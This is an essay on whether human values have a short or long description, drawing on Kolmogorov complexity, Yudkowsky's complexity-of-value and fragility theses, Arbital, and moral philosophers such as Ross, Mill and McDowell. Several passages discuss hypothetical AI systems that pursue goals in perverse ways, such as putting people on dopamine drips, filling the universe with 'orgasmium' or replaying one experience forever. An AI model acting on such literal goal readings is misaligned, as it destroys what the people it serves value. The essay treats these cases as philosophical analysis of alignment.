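# Are Human Values Simple or Complex, and How Much of the Brain Do They Take Up?

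## What "simple", "complex" and "capacity" mean here

Human values are whatever people treat as good, right or worth pursuing, at least partly for its own sake. Moral values are the ones that concern right and wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a short principle could state them, and psychologists have tried to count and sort them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, ask how much information a machine would need in order to share them. In early 2026, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, claimed under the post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* that human values are far from simple, but not so large that they fill the brain's spare capacity. To check that claim, we first have to decide what "simple" and "large" measure, whose values are at issue, and what it would mean for a brain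 to have spare capacity.

### Four things people call complexity

Someone who calls values complex may mean that there are many of them, that judgments vary along many independent scales, or dimensions, or that specifying values takes many bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. They may also mean that leaving out even a small part ruins the whole, which alignment researchers call the fragility of value.

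Counting values is the least reliable measure of their complexity, because the total depends on how one groups them. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. The list has eighteen entries if one counts the groups separated by semicolons and more than thirty if one counts the items inside them.

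Promise-keeping is an example of a value that can be simple in one of the four senses and complex in another. John Rawls stated its rule in one sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts: anyone who says "I promise to do X" in appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions apply. His sentence is about 130 characters long, or roughly a thousand bits at eight bits per character. But he said little about the excusing conditions, beyond noting that a promise must be voluntary and deliberate. W. D. Ross's *What Makes Right Acts Right?* describes an obvious case, in which a person may break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose in order to prevent a serious accident. T. M. Scanlon's later principle lists six conditions about what each party intends and knows, and it still needs an exception for "special justification".

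A value about breaking promises might give a verdict of "excused" or "not excused" in each of a thousand kinds of situation. If the verdicts follow no pattern, writing them down takes a thousand bits. If breaking a promise is excused exactly when keeping it would do more harm, that one-line rule can replace the whole list. In both cases there is a single value, and its verdicts lie on a single scale. The shorter description is more fragile, because one wrong word in the rule ("less" for "more") reverses nearly every verdict, while one wrong entry in the patternless list affects only one kind of situation.

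People most easily confuse dimensions with bits. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that values are low-dimensional because language models often seem to represent good and evil along one or a few internal directions. Someone replied that such a direction only ranks things on a scale the model has already learned. The model probably has one or a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number.

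Real judgments look messier than the imaginary table. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested a rule even plainer than promise-keeping, "no cutting in line", with 25 scenarios set at a deli, an airport security check and a bathroom. They recruited 407 people online, kept the 301 who passed the attention checks, and asked them whether cutting was acceptable in each case. A flat ban would have produced near-unanimous refusals, and a ban with one exception, for people who are not asking for the main service, would have produced a clean split. Instead, the share of approvals varied by degrees from case to case. Neither short formula fitted, even though the scenarios involved one rule and few separate dimensions. When participants rated how much better or worse off each party would be, their ratings for the people in line rose and fell together.

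But the gradient is weaker evidence of complexity than it looks. Each participant could only answer yes or no, so the same gradient would appear if each person applied a different clear-cut rule. Also, a table of the majority verdicts on all 25 scenarios takes only 25 bits for a reader who already has the scenarios, although it wouldn't help her predict the verdict on a new one.

### Description length

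Bits are the sense that the claim about the brain needs, because storage also comes in bits. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define for a string x as

K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes U print x and halt, and |p| is the length of the program in bits. A million repetitions of "01" make a string two million bits long, but the program only has to hold the instruction to repeat and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

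One can treat values as a function V, rather than a string. V takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict or a ranking. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) defines the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. For V, this length is K(V), the description length of values.

The definition depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. A program written in language A will run in language B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program, so the values of K(x) in the two languages differ by at most some constant C, for every x. This bound is informative for very long objects but much less so for short ones. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice C can be arbitrarily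 large. If V takes 50,000 bits in one language and the interpreter takes a million, the bound puts almost no limit on the figure in the other language. One could even design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole of human values. The bound would still hold, because the interpreter would contain the description of those values and its length would be counted in C. A figure for K(V) is therefore meaningful only if the language was fixed beforehand and has no values built into it.

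No program can compute K exactly for every string. If one could, a short second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a billion bits. But the second program would itself be far shorter than a billion bits, so that string's K could not exceed a billion. Any program that produces x does give an upper bound, since K(x) can be no greater than that program's length. Lower bounds are harder to prove, because, by a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's that Finzi and colleagues cite, any given formal system has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any specific string has a K greater than L, even though nearly all strings are nearly incompressible. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. So someone who thinks values are simple could prove it by producing a short program that captures them, while someone who thinks they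 are complex has to argue from failed attempts and indirect evidence.

Much of the information that values seem to require may be knowledge about the world. "Excused when keeping the promise does more harm" is a short rule for a reader who knows what harm is, what promises are and how accidents happen. Conditional description length, K(V | W), is the length of the shortest program that produces V when given a world model W as input, so it doesn't count knowledge that W already contains. Finzi and colleagues give the comparable example of image labelling, where the aim is to predict labels from pictures rather than to generate pictures. Apart from a small constant, K(V) cannot exceed K(W) plus K(V | W), and in principle K(W) could make up nearly all of that sum.

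Such a reference can make a description much shorter, as the human genome shows. Dynomight estimates in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025) that one person's DNA, compressed as well as possible from scratch, takes about 4.6 billion bits. Fewer than 120 million bits are enough for a receiver who already has a reference human genome. The figures differ by a factor of almost forty because the second counts only the information that the reference doesn't supply.

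K also doesn't depend on running time. A program counts as short even if it would need longer than the age of the universe to finish. The LessWrong commenter grants that, with no limit on computation, a few bits might pick out human values, since simple physical laws ultimately produced both people and everything they learned from. Arbital makes a similar concession: a Turing machine with perhaps a hundred states might find values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Such a program would also need bits to specify which species counts as a match. No brain or computer could use this kind of description.

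The compute-bounded version therefore admits only programs that finish within a time limit T. Finzi and colleagues minimise

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

over all programs P that meet the limit and assign probabilities to the data X. The term |P| is the length of the model. The other term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the model fails to predict. If X is a large body of moral judgments, |P| measures the regularities that a mind with limited time can use, and the leftover bits cover the rest, slips and passing moods included. Raising T can only shorten the total or leave it unchanged.

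The time limit can make a very large difference. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started from only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, which are both short to state. The trained network is large and contains a great deal of information for a player who cannot repeat the training, although by the unbounded measure it contains little beyond the rules and the algorithm. Finzi and colleagues' bounded measure can also take a fixed string as given, such as an already trained model. Applied to values, this gives a compute-bounded K(V | W), the version closest to what a brain needs to store once it has learned about the world.

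### Whose values, and at what time

All these measures apply to what people value, whether or not they are right to value it. Awad and colleagues likewise say that their study concerns what people think is morally right and leaves open what is right. A one-sentence moral theory could be true even if it took megabytes to describe the psychology of the people who reject it.

Evidence about moral values does not automatically apply to other values. Frankena's list includes good character and just distribution, but also aesthetic experience and novelty. A study could reduce moral judgments to three factors without explaining why people like music. A limit on storage carries over more easily, because moral values cannot take up more room in the brain than all values together.

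One person's values and humanity's shared values need separate accounts too. Dynomight points out that compressing a genome against a reference discards whatever does not vary between people, although the most crucial DNA often varies least. Surveys that look for the dimensions along which people differ miss shared values in the same way. If everyone dislikes agony, that dislike won't show up as a dimension, yet any specification of human values has to include it. A full record of humanity's values would need a shared core plus a file of differences for each of several billion people. The claim about spare capacity concerns only what one person's brain can hold.

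The values people hold now may also differ from those they would hold after reflection, meaning after thinking their judgments through and making them consistent. Several writers quoted in the footnotes to *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* regard present values as contradictory or fluid. Reflection might shorten the description of a person's values by removing arbitrary exceptions, or lengthen it by adding considerations nobody had noticed. If computation is unlimited, the shortest description of the reflective values can be no longer than a program that stores the present values, the procedure for reflecting and the experiences that go into it, and works out the result. Under a time limit, that bound can fail because the program may take too long to run, which is also why the rules of the game can't replace AlphaZero's trained network.

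Arguments constantly conflate these things, and often conflate values with their generators, the innate machinery that turns experience into values. A reader of *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* asked whether a small genome, which has room only for generators about as complex as tens or hundreds of rough face detectors, contradicts the thesis that values are complex. It need not. As a comment in the 2026 discussion explains, the length of a reward function, the rule that scores states or actions and so trains a learner, is a poor bound on the length of what the learner ends up valuing, because the training data also add information. Gordon Worley, whom the post's footnotes also quote, holds that values have a simple, universal structure with rich content within it, so either side could cite him.

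### Capacity and spare capacity

Capacity means the number of bits that a brain or a network can store. As Dynomight describes storage, an object that can represent 2ⁿ different patterns can store n bits, whichever pattern it currently contains. A disk full of zeros has a large capacity but almost no content. Spare capacity is the storage not needed for perception, movement, language, factual knowledge and other functions.

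Values can occupy much more storage in the brain than their description length suggests, because the brain need not store them in the shortest possible form. The compute-bounded K(V | W) is best read as a lower bound on that storage, since a redundant encoding could take up many times as much room. The same connections between neurons may also encode both values and factual knowledge, in which case the brain has no separate store of values to measure. The claim that values leave capacity unused therefore requires estimates of both the storage available and the storage values occupy, and a small K(V | W) alone does not tell us how much they occupy.

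Brain scans taken during a moral judgment show which tissue becomes more active, not how many bits it takes to describe human values. A program of a few hundred bytes can keep an entire processor busy, while a full archive sits idle on the disk. Similarly, moral judgment could activate much of the brain even if values have a short description, or only one small region if they need a long one.

### Three positions

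One view is that values are simple, meaning that all of them follow from a short description, perhaps a single principle such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure. Arbital argues that values are too complex to compress into a brief instruction to a machine. The LessWrong commenter holds that values are complex but bounded, and small compared with the brain's storage capacity.

The views of Arbital and the commenter are compatible. Arbital illustrates fragility with an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that is 1,000 bytes long. Eight thousand incompressible bits would be too many to sum up in a slogan, but they would fit on a single printed page.

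## The argument that values cannot be compressed into a few rules

The best-known argument against reducing human values to a few rules comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. He set most of it out in blog posts between 2007 and 2009. His thesis, which he called complexity of value, is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so no single rule or handful of rules generates them.

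Arbital states the thesis as a claim about an AI whose programmers must finish its goals before they switch it on, and which can learn nothing more from people afterwards. Those goals would have to contain a large amount of data, or the AI would do the wrong things. If the AI could still learn from people, its instructions could be quite short, such as "find out what those people want, then do it", because human brains already contain the missing information. Arbital excludes such "meta" solutions from the thesis, and adds that nobody yet knows a simple one that works.

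Yudkowsky bases his argument on the origin of human drives, the detail hidden in the words people use for them, and the bad results of replacing human values with simple substitutes.

### Many drives from one criterion

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why natural selection didn't produce creatures that care only about reproduction. Selection favours genes by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves through its own offspring and relatives who share them. Yet people use condoms and eat sweets that do them no good, and nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century.

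A creature whose only goal was to leave descendants is possible in principle. It wouldn't need hunger to make it eat, because it could work out that starving animals leave no descendants. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself. But such a creature would have to understand how food, winters, alliances and kinship affect reproduction, and for millions of years no brain could. Animals instead had reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A child who found fatty food rewarding ate it and was more likely to survive the winter, without anyone having to foresee the winter. Separate rewards evolved for eating, sex, nest-building, helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering things. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences,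 they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had, because reusing those rewards was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around one explicit goal.

People now pursue these rewards even when doing so doesn't help them reproduce, as when they have sex with contraception or listen to Bach on a CD. Yudkowsky writes that the single goal of reproduction "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

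This history is a good reason to expect many values, but a weaker reason to expect that they need a long description. A thousand drives that followed one pattern could be described briefly, and the genome had limited room to specify drives.

One critic of Yudkowsky argued that the history of human values lets us compress them after all. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, judged positions with a function of some 8,000 parts. The critic argued that anyone who lost all 8,000 could rebuild something equally good from the single aim of winning at chess, and that human values might likewise be implementation details of a simpler target. Another commenter answered that if Deep Blue had enjoyed those parts for their own sake, whether or not it won, they would be its values, and winning would only be its programmers' aim. That answer seems right, because a person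 who learns about inclusive fitness does not start to want it, so describing the criterion that shaped her values does not describe the values themselves.

It is harder to say which of the drives count as values. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked what was wrong with the idea that values are simple. He granted that people's apparent values are complex, but suggested that if someone's actual values are the ones she would endorse after reflection, she might discard many of her drives as mere behaviour. A commenter asked whether he would give up boredom, sympathy for other conscious people, or the wish not to have an outside agent shape him too much. Dai replied that he might. He knew he felt boredom but saw no clear reason to turn that emotion into a preference, and when he thought about the other two for long enough, he was no longer sure why he should keep them either.

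Another reply put the burden of proof on Dai, on the grounds that very few of the goals a mind could have are simple. A mind would have a simple goal only if it had been built cleanly around an explicit one, and human minds are full of accidental complexity. On this view, expecting all the data in a brain to amount to a short summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai objected that some of the complexity clearly has nothing to do with what people value, such as the random cursing of a person with Tourette's syndrome or exactly how easily some people become addicted to gambling. The reply therefore needs a further argument that a substantial part of the remaining complexity does matter, including to people who would discard it on reflection.

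Arbital uses a similar count of possibilities, stating that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes compress to 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, about 1 in 10²⁴, because ten bytes are 80 bits, and 1 in 1,024 is roughly the figure for saving ten bits. But the count applies to strings chosen at random, and people did not get their values at random. Evolution and upbringing both leave regularities, and one participant in Dai's discussion noted that whole classes of things, including much of mathematics, tend to be simple. The count is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing about where values come from, but anyone who knows more has to look at what happens when people try to write the short rule.

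### What short sentences leave out

The rule "make people happy" depends on what counts as "worthwhile happiness", which is hard to specify. Arbital describes a programmer trying to explain this to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer then explains that people's relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds something that the earlier ones did not imply. Yudkowsky called this the hidden complexity of wishes in the title of another November 2007 post.

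People often defend a short rule by saying that everything else they care about is a means to it. Arbital tests this defense with freedom and happiness. A little more freedom can make a person a little happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness and had little power might well promote freedom. A powerful agent with the same goal would have better options, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and would have no further use for freedom. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in that case values freedom as more than a means.

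Both examples depend on an AI that interprets its instructions strangely, which Richard Loosemore argued is unrealistic. Kaj Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) explains why. An AI that understood "maximise human happiness" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring an enormous amount of context. It would have failed much easier tests long before, for instance by writing a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. Sotala, who had defended Yudkowsky's side in stronger terms, accepted the criticism. Very few concepts fit into a brief sentence or a list of necessary and sufficient conditions, so the difficulty of defining happiness may be only a special case of the difficulty of defining anything.

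If so, much of the detail in "make people happy" belongs to the world model W, and K(V | W) might be small even though K(V) is large. Sotala still thought complexity of value sounded correct, but he found it much less intuitively appealing because learning programs had picked up complicated concepts as a side effect of fairly simple tasks, such as judging whether English sentences are valid.

He did think that values might be harder to learn than most other concepts. He mainly suggested that they have many degrees of freedom, so two minds could agree on every familiar case and then extend their values in different directions. A commenter whom Sotala quotes gives the example of an AI that starts out with roughly human views on animal welfare but, because it doesn't eat, could come to treat a cow's life as equal to a human's much faster than people would. Sotala also describes a socially successful,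 even charismatic, person with strong psychopathic traits who wrongly believed until a rather late age that crying was a deliberate social strategy. People can evidently behave as expected without the understanding that usually underlies the behavior. The information needed to settle such differences adds to K(V | W), because knowledge of the world alone does not determine it.

Arbital gives a reason to expect that many bits of this kind remain. Factual reasoning has a simple core, mainly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. This core let a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes later work out general relativity. According to Arbital, goodness has no comparable core, so an AI that has learned to act well on one set of moral problems may fail on the next. This is closer to a prediction than an argument, since someone who believed in a simple moral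 core would expect the opposite.

### Simple rules and their outcomes

Finally, Yudkowsky argues that simple substitutes for human values lead to bad futures. His readers often imagined these futures as monotonous, such as a universe of "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In a separate post, Wei Dai objected that simple values can lead to complex outcomes, so a rich and varied future need not require complex values.

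Evolution supports him, since selection for fitness alone has produced forests and brains. Wolfram Science, the website of Stephen Wolfram's book on simple programs, similarly predicts that technology will use more and more complex behaviour even for comparatively simple purposes. One commenter concluded that a superintelligence intent on making orgasmium would create enormous complexity along the way. Another replied that this would be the complexity of machinery, which most people don't value for its own sake, while human morality is concerned with conscious minds and their societies. Both can be right, because the orgasmium future may be full of elaborate machinery and still be terrible. But neither fact shows how many bits its maker's values take up.

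Whether a universe of orgasmium is terrible also depends on who is judging. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure matters, can call it excellent. Dai drew a wider conclusion from such cases. If the evolutionary argument had worked, it would have shown that anyone who considers her own values simple is mistaken about them. He thought its defenders might have to fall back on the weaker claim that such people's plans would be bad by the defenders' own values. This weakens the claim that all humans have complex values, but only slightly weakens the claim that most do, because the hedonist's reaction is evidence mainly about the hedonist.

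Besides, hedonism is longer than its slogan. In reply to Dai, a commenter listed some of the things that even a utilitarian has to decide:

- how to count duplicate minds
- whether a program becomes ten times more valuable when it stores a larger number in its reward register
- what to do about infinite populations
- whether the total or the average matters

A different answer to any one of these leads to very different preferences. The same commenter said that utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years towards a version of their theory precise enough to program. Dai answered that hardly anyone had a reason to try until recently, and that a person who wanted to know only her own values would not need to persuade the others. Neither estimated how long the finished theory would be. It might fill several pages and still be far shorter than a full account of everything people care about.

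Moral values could be simple even if human values as a whole are not. The LessWrong wiki entry on complexity of value acknowledges that perhaps only some values are morally relevant, and that these could form a manageable subset. Philosophers who look for a single principle of morality are making a claim about that subset.

### Fragility and the missing boredom

Fragility is a separate thesis, about what happens when part of a specification is missing. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 bytes of the 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95 per cent one might expect.

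In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but no boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

Omitting a single value can do great damage, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the best experience is worth 100 points and a million others are worth 99 each. A mind without boredom would repeat the best one a million times, for 100 million points, rather than have a million different experiences for 99 million. People who do get bored might value each repetition at half the previous one. For them, the repetitions would total less than 200 points (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), while the different experiences would still be worth 99 million. To gain about one per cent by its own count, the mind would lose all but about 0.0002 per cent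 of the value by theirs.

This happens only if the mind is powerful and pushes its choice to the maximum. A person with ordinary habits and limited means who never got bored would just lead a repetitive life. The example also works only if repetition reduces the worth of everything else. If novelty were one of ten equally important goods whose values added up, a mind that ignored it would lose at most a tenth of the total value.

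Several critics doubted that a capable mind would lack boredom. They argued that an agent that does science or builds spaceships has to explore to avoid getting stuck, so it should avoid repetition whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky had already argued that most goal-directed agents would explore only as long as that was useful, then spend the rest of their time on the best option they had found. In the example, the mind has no reason to explore once it has found the 100-point experience. The critics have a stronger case where the search never ends, such as when competitors keep changing what works. But this exploration would still serve some other goal, and nothing ensures that it would produce the kind of variety people enjoy.

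Yudkowsky also considers omissions besides boredom fatal. He describes a mind that seeks the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. In a third case, an agent makes real discoveries in a universe where nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible.

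The LessWrong wiki compares fragile values to a telephone number, because someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90 per cent like their friend. One critic answered that values are more like a phone book, which is still 90 per cent intact if one number in ten is missing. People often lose their taste for fishing or snorkelling and remain almost the same people. Both comparisons are compatible with *Value is Fragile*, in which Yudkowsky writes that only some losses would destroy all value. The telephone number is a fair comparison only for those losses.

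His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the worst values to lose. Losing any one of them would remove most of the expected value of the future, while humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few. This is in slight tension with the complexity thesis, because it makes most of what matters depend on a very short list. But the words on the list also leave out detail. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, for example, so a rule about boredom has to distinguish the repetitions that matter from those that don't.

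The telephone number example also shows that something can be fragile without being complex. Ten digits contain only about 33 bits, yet getting one wrong can connect the caller to a stranger. Fragility also doesn't make a good future unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that, without serious efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. But it adds that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, and powered flight is still common because engineers aimed for it.

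### Whether limited comprehension limits values

The arguments so far concern the minimum complexity of human values. In a more recent LessWrong thread, one participant argued for an upper limit. People can pursue only what they can consider and reason about, so their values cannot go beyond what they can comprehend, at least until they start to modify their own minds. Comprehending a thing here means grasping how it normally behaves, as a caveman comprehends his spear without knowing about atoms. Similarly, someone may want foods to keep tasting as they do without knowing any of the chemistry, and that wish is much simpler than a list of the chemicals and their flavours. The participant also cited Yudkowsky's account of evolution, in which human drives took their form partly because early brains could not handle anything more sophisticated.

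The main critic in the thread denied that people comprehend their values. In the critic's view, people judge each case with mental machinery they cannot inspect and find reasons afterwards. Their judgments about familiar cases also reveal little about unfamiliar ones, and simple extrapolation becomes less reliable as cases become less familiar. The participant replied that this hidden machinery, such as whatever makes a song seem beautiful, can count as part of human comprehension. In any case, the proposal was meant only to keep an AI from accidentally disturbing human values, which did not require it to predict them in strange situations.

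With that reply, the limit is almost certainly right, because values cannot be more complex than the brain that produces them, together with whatever it draws on from outside. But it is also almost useless, because if all the brain's machinery counts as comprehension, the limit is the size of the whole brain, and values could take up one per cent of it or ninety. A stricter limit, set by what people can reason about explicitly, would tell us much more, but the song is a counterexample, since people can recognise that a song is beautiful without being able to say how they do it.

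### No number of bits

The complexity thesis does not include an estimate of how many bits values take. The closest is Arbital's remark that William Frankena's list of values would not fit into one page of Python code. A page of fifty lines with sixty characters each contains 24,000 bits, so on this reading values need more than that, but the remark gives no upper limit. Yudkowsky's thousand shards are no more precise, since they would total 100,000 bits at 100 bits each and a billion at a million bits each.

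Arbital also writes that "worthwhile happiness" would be at least as hard to program by hand as a formal rule for recognising cats in pictures, which it considers impossible. This claim is about what programmers can write down, and a rule can be hard to write down without being long. Similarly, for the thesis to be true, Arbital requires only that there be no short specification that developers could both reliably know to be good enough and use with realistic methods. The thesis could therefore be true even if a short description of human values existed but nobody could identify it.

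## Whether morality has one principle, many, or none that can be written down

Moral philosophers have had the best chance of finding a short description of morality, but they still disagree about whether one exists. Monists think that a single principle or value lies behind all the others, and pluralists think there are several. In 1983 the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy described a progress from monism through pluralism to particularism, the view that there are no moral principles at all (quoted in Paya 2008, *Jonathan Dancy's Particularism*). But the number of principles is a poor guide to the number of bits needed to describe morality, because most of the information may lie in how people apply the principles.

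### One value or several

Jeremy Bentham held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, so the right act is the one that leads to the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. John Stuart Mill kept this principle but thought that some kinds of pleasure were more valuable than others. To find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, he asked which one "all or almost all who have experience of both" prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes two readings of this test. On the first, the judges only detect which pleasure is better, so there are at least two basic values. On the second, their preference makes it better, so there is one basic value and Mill's principle remains a short sentence. But applying that principle requires knowing everything that experienced people prefer, which the sentence doesn't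 specify.

Monists' best argument is that they can explain what pluralists merely list. A hedonist, for example, can say that friendship, knowledge and beauty are all good because they give people pleasure. She can also say how much of one is worth giving up for another, because she measures them all in the same unit. The philosopher Patricia Marino objects that an explanation isn't better just because it uses fewer principles. If there are several basic values, an explanation that mentions only one is false.

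Pluralists start from the experience of choosing. Someone who gives up an evening with a friend to finish important work may be right to do so and still reasonably regret missing the evening. That would be odd if the two options contained different amounts of the same thing, since nobody regrets taking ten pounds instead of five. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams concluded from such regret that the option given up can have a kind of value that the chosen one does not replace.

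Thomas Hurka replied that monists can explain regret too. Suppose we can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. We should choose the ten, but we can still regret that the second person gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that, for a monist, this is not a moral loss, because only the total matters morally and choosing the ten makes it higher. Hurka's reply shows that regret does not prove pluralism, since we may just feel sorry for the second person. It is less convincing for broken promises, because many people think they still owe something to the person they let down, even if they were right to break the promise.

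Mill's higher pleasures lead to a similar dispute. If no number of doughnuts could make up for losing a great novel, the two seem to have different kinds of value. A monist can reply that each doughnut adds less value than the last. If the first is worth one unit and every later one is worth half as much as the one before, all the doughnuts in the world are worth less than two units, and a novel worth three is better. James Griffin thought this didn't cover every case, because a person might prefer the novel to any number of doughnuts even if she never tired of them.

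Whether monism or pluralism is right affects which information counts as part of human values. For a hedonist, the rate at which people tire of doughnuts is a fact about psychology, so it belongs to the world model W and adds nothing to K(V | W). For a pluralist, the amount of pleasure worth giving up for some knowledge is part of what people value, so it adds to K(V | W). But hedonism has this advantage only if pleasure is one thing. A theory with "well-being" as its only value may be monist in name only, because the word can stand for a list that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement.

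### Seven duties and their weights

The best-known pluralist list of duties is W. D. Ross's, in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*:

- keeping promises, which for Ross includes telling the truth
- making up for wrongs one has done
- returning kindnesses
- seeing that people get the good things they deserve
- helping others
- improving oneself
- not harming others

Ross called these prima facie duties. Each always counts in favour of an act, but a weightier duty can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do once all the duties are considered. He therefore listed the duties but gave no formula for weighing them.

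The same list of seven duties could go with a very short missing formula or a very long one. Suppose each duty can favour an act or oppose it, with ten degrees of strength either way, or have no bearing on it. Each duty then has 21 possible settings, which gives 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, combinations. If every duty had a fixed weight, seven eight-bit numbers (56 bits) and a very short program to do the adding would settle all the conflicts. If the verdicts followed no pattern, they would have to be listed in a table of 1.8 billion bits, one for each combination.

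Fixed weights are probably too simple. Ruth Chang considers a conflict between prudence and the duty to help an innocent victim who is far away. How much the distance matters depends on other facts about the choice, so a separate weight for distance would not be enough. She also argues that adding pleasure to a life while changing nothing else can make the life worse, by upsetting its balance. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance must then be another dimension of value. Both accounts can lead to the same verdicts, so the number of dimensions depends partly on how one describes them.

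Some conflicts may have no right answer, as Isaiah Berlin thought was true of some conflicts between liberty and equality. Such conflicts would hardly lengthen the description, because "neither is better" would be a third possible verdict, and an entry in the table would take at most about 1.6 bits instead of one. Two values with no common unit don't always lead to such conflicts. Williams pointed out that people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other.

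Pluralists most often explain how people weigh different values by appealing to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for a trained ability to see what a situation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that, without further explanation, this looks like "a kind of magical vision". Naming the ability also does not answer the question of size, because it does not show how much information the ability contains.

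### What a kind person sees

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes kindness as his example. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes, though, the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and sparing the first person's feelings would be wrong. So to be reliably kind, she must also be sensitive to fairness and, by the same reasoning, to whatever the other virtues require. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity, so one cannot write separate rules for kindness and fairness and then combine them.

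McDowell also argues that this sensitivity is uncodifiable, meaning that nobody could write all of it down. He says that anyone who writes a set of rules, however subtle, will eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically seems wrong to her, even though she has not changed her mind. For example, a woman might miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for the friend and her knowledge of the trouble explain what she did, but they would explain it equally well if she had thought she ought to be somewhere else. A full explanation must also include why the friend's trouble stood out to her as the fact to act on. A ranking of her concerns would explain this, but he thinks nobody could draw one up in advance for every situation.

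He offers little direct argument for this and says it should be obvious to anyone without prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions some evidence for it, namely that brilliant philosophers have looked for true moral principles throughout history without reaching wide agreement. But philosophers would also disagree if a correct code existed and was hard to find.

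McDowell rejects the assumption that a person can judge consistently only by following a rule. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to add 2 each time. The pupil continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008 and can't see that he has made a mistake. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with the correct rule, and he might even have stated the rule in the usual words. According to McDowell, people agree on how to continue the series because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, which no formula can supply by itself. He argues that if arithmetic can be rational while depending on this shared sense, moral judgment can be too.

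So the written length of a rule leaves out what its reader contributes, but that contribution may be limited. McDowell grants that a scientist might use a physiological mechanism to predict how someone will continue the series, but he thinks this would not capture what it is to follow the rule, because a person could write the right numbers while feeling that they were doing it out of habit rather than reason. He may be right, but a program that gave the same verdicts as a virtuous person would still describe V, even if it lacked her understanding.

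### Pleasure taken in cruelty

McDowell doubts that rules can settle conflicts between reasons. Dancy goes further and thinks that a fact that favours an act in one case can count for nothing, or even against the act, in another. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* describes this view as a holistic theory of reasons.

Pleasure is a good test of whether the same feature always counts in favour of an act. The pleasure that children will take in a party is a reason to hold it. But if a man enjoys tormenting a dog, most people would say that his enjoyment counts for nothing, or that it makes the cruelty worse. If pleasure always counted in favour of an act, his enjoyment would be a reason for the torment, though the dog's suffering would outweigh it. Each spectator who enjoyed the scene would add another reason, and a large enough crowd would make the torment right.

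Holists explain such reversals by separating a reason from the background conditions that affect it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a funny remark, an appreciative audience allows the humour to be a reason for making the remark, and a gloomy mood that needs breaking strengthens that reason. If the remark is also offensive, that can defeat the reason entirely rather than just outweigh it. In the case of the dog, cruelty defeats the reason that pleasure would otherwise give.

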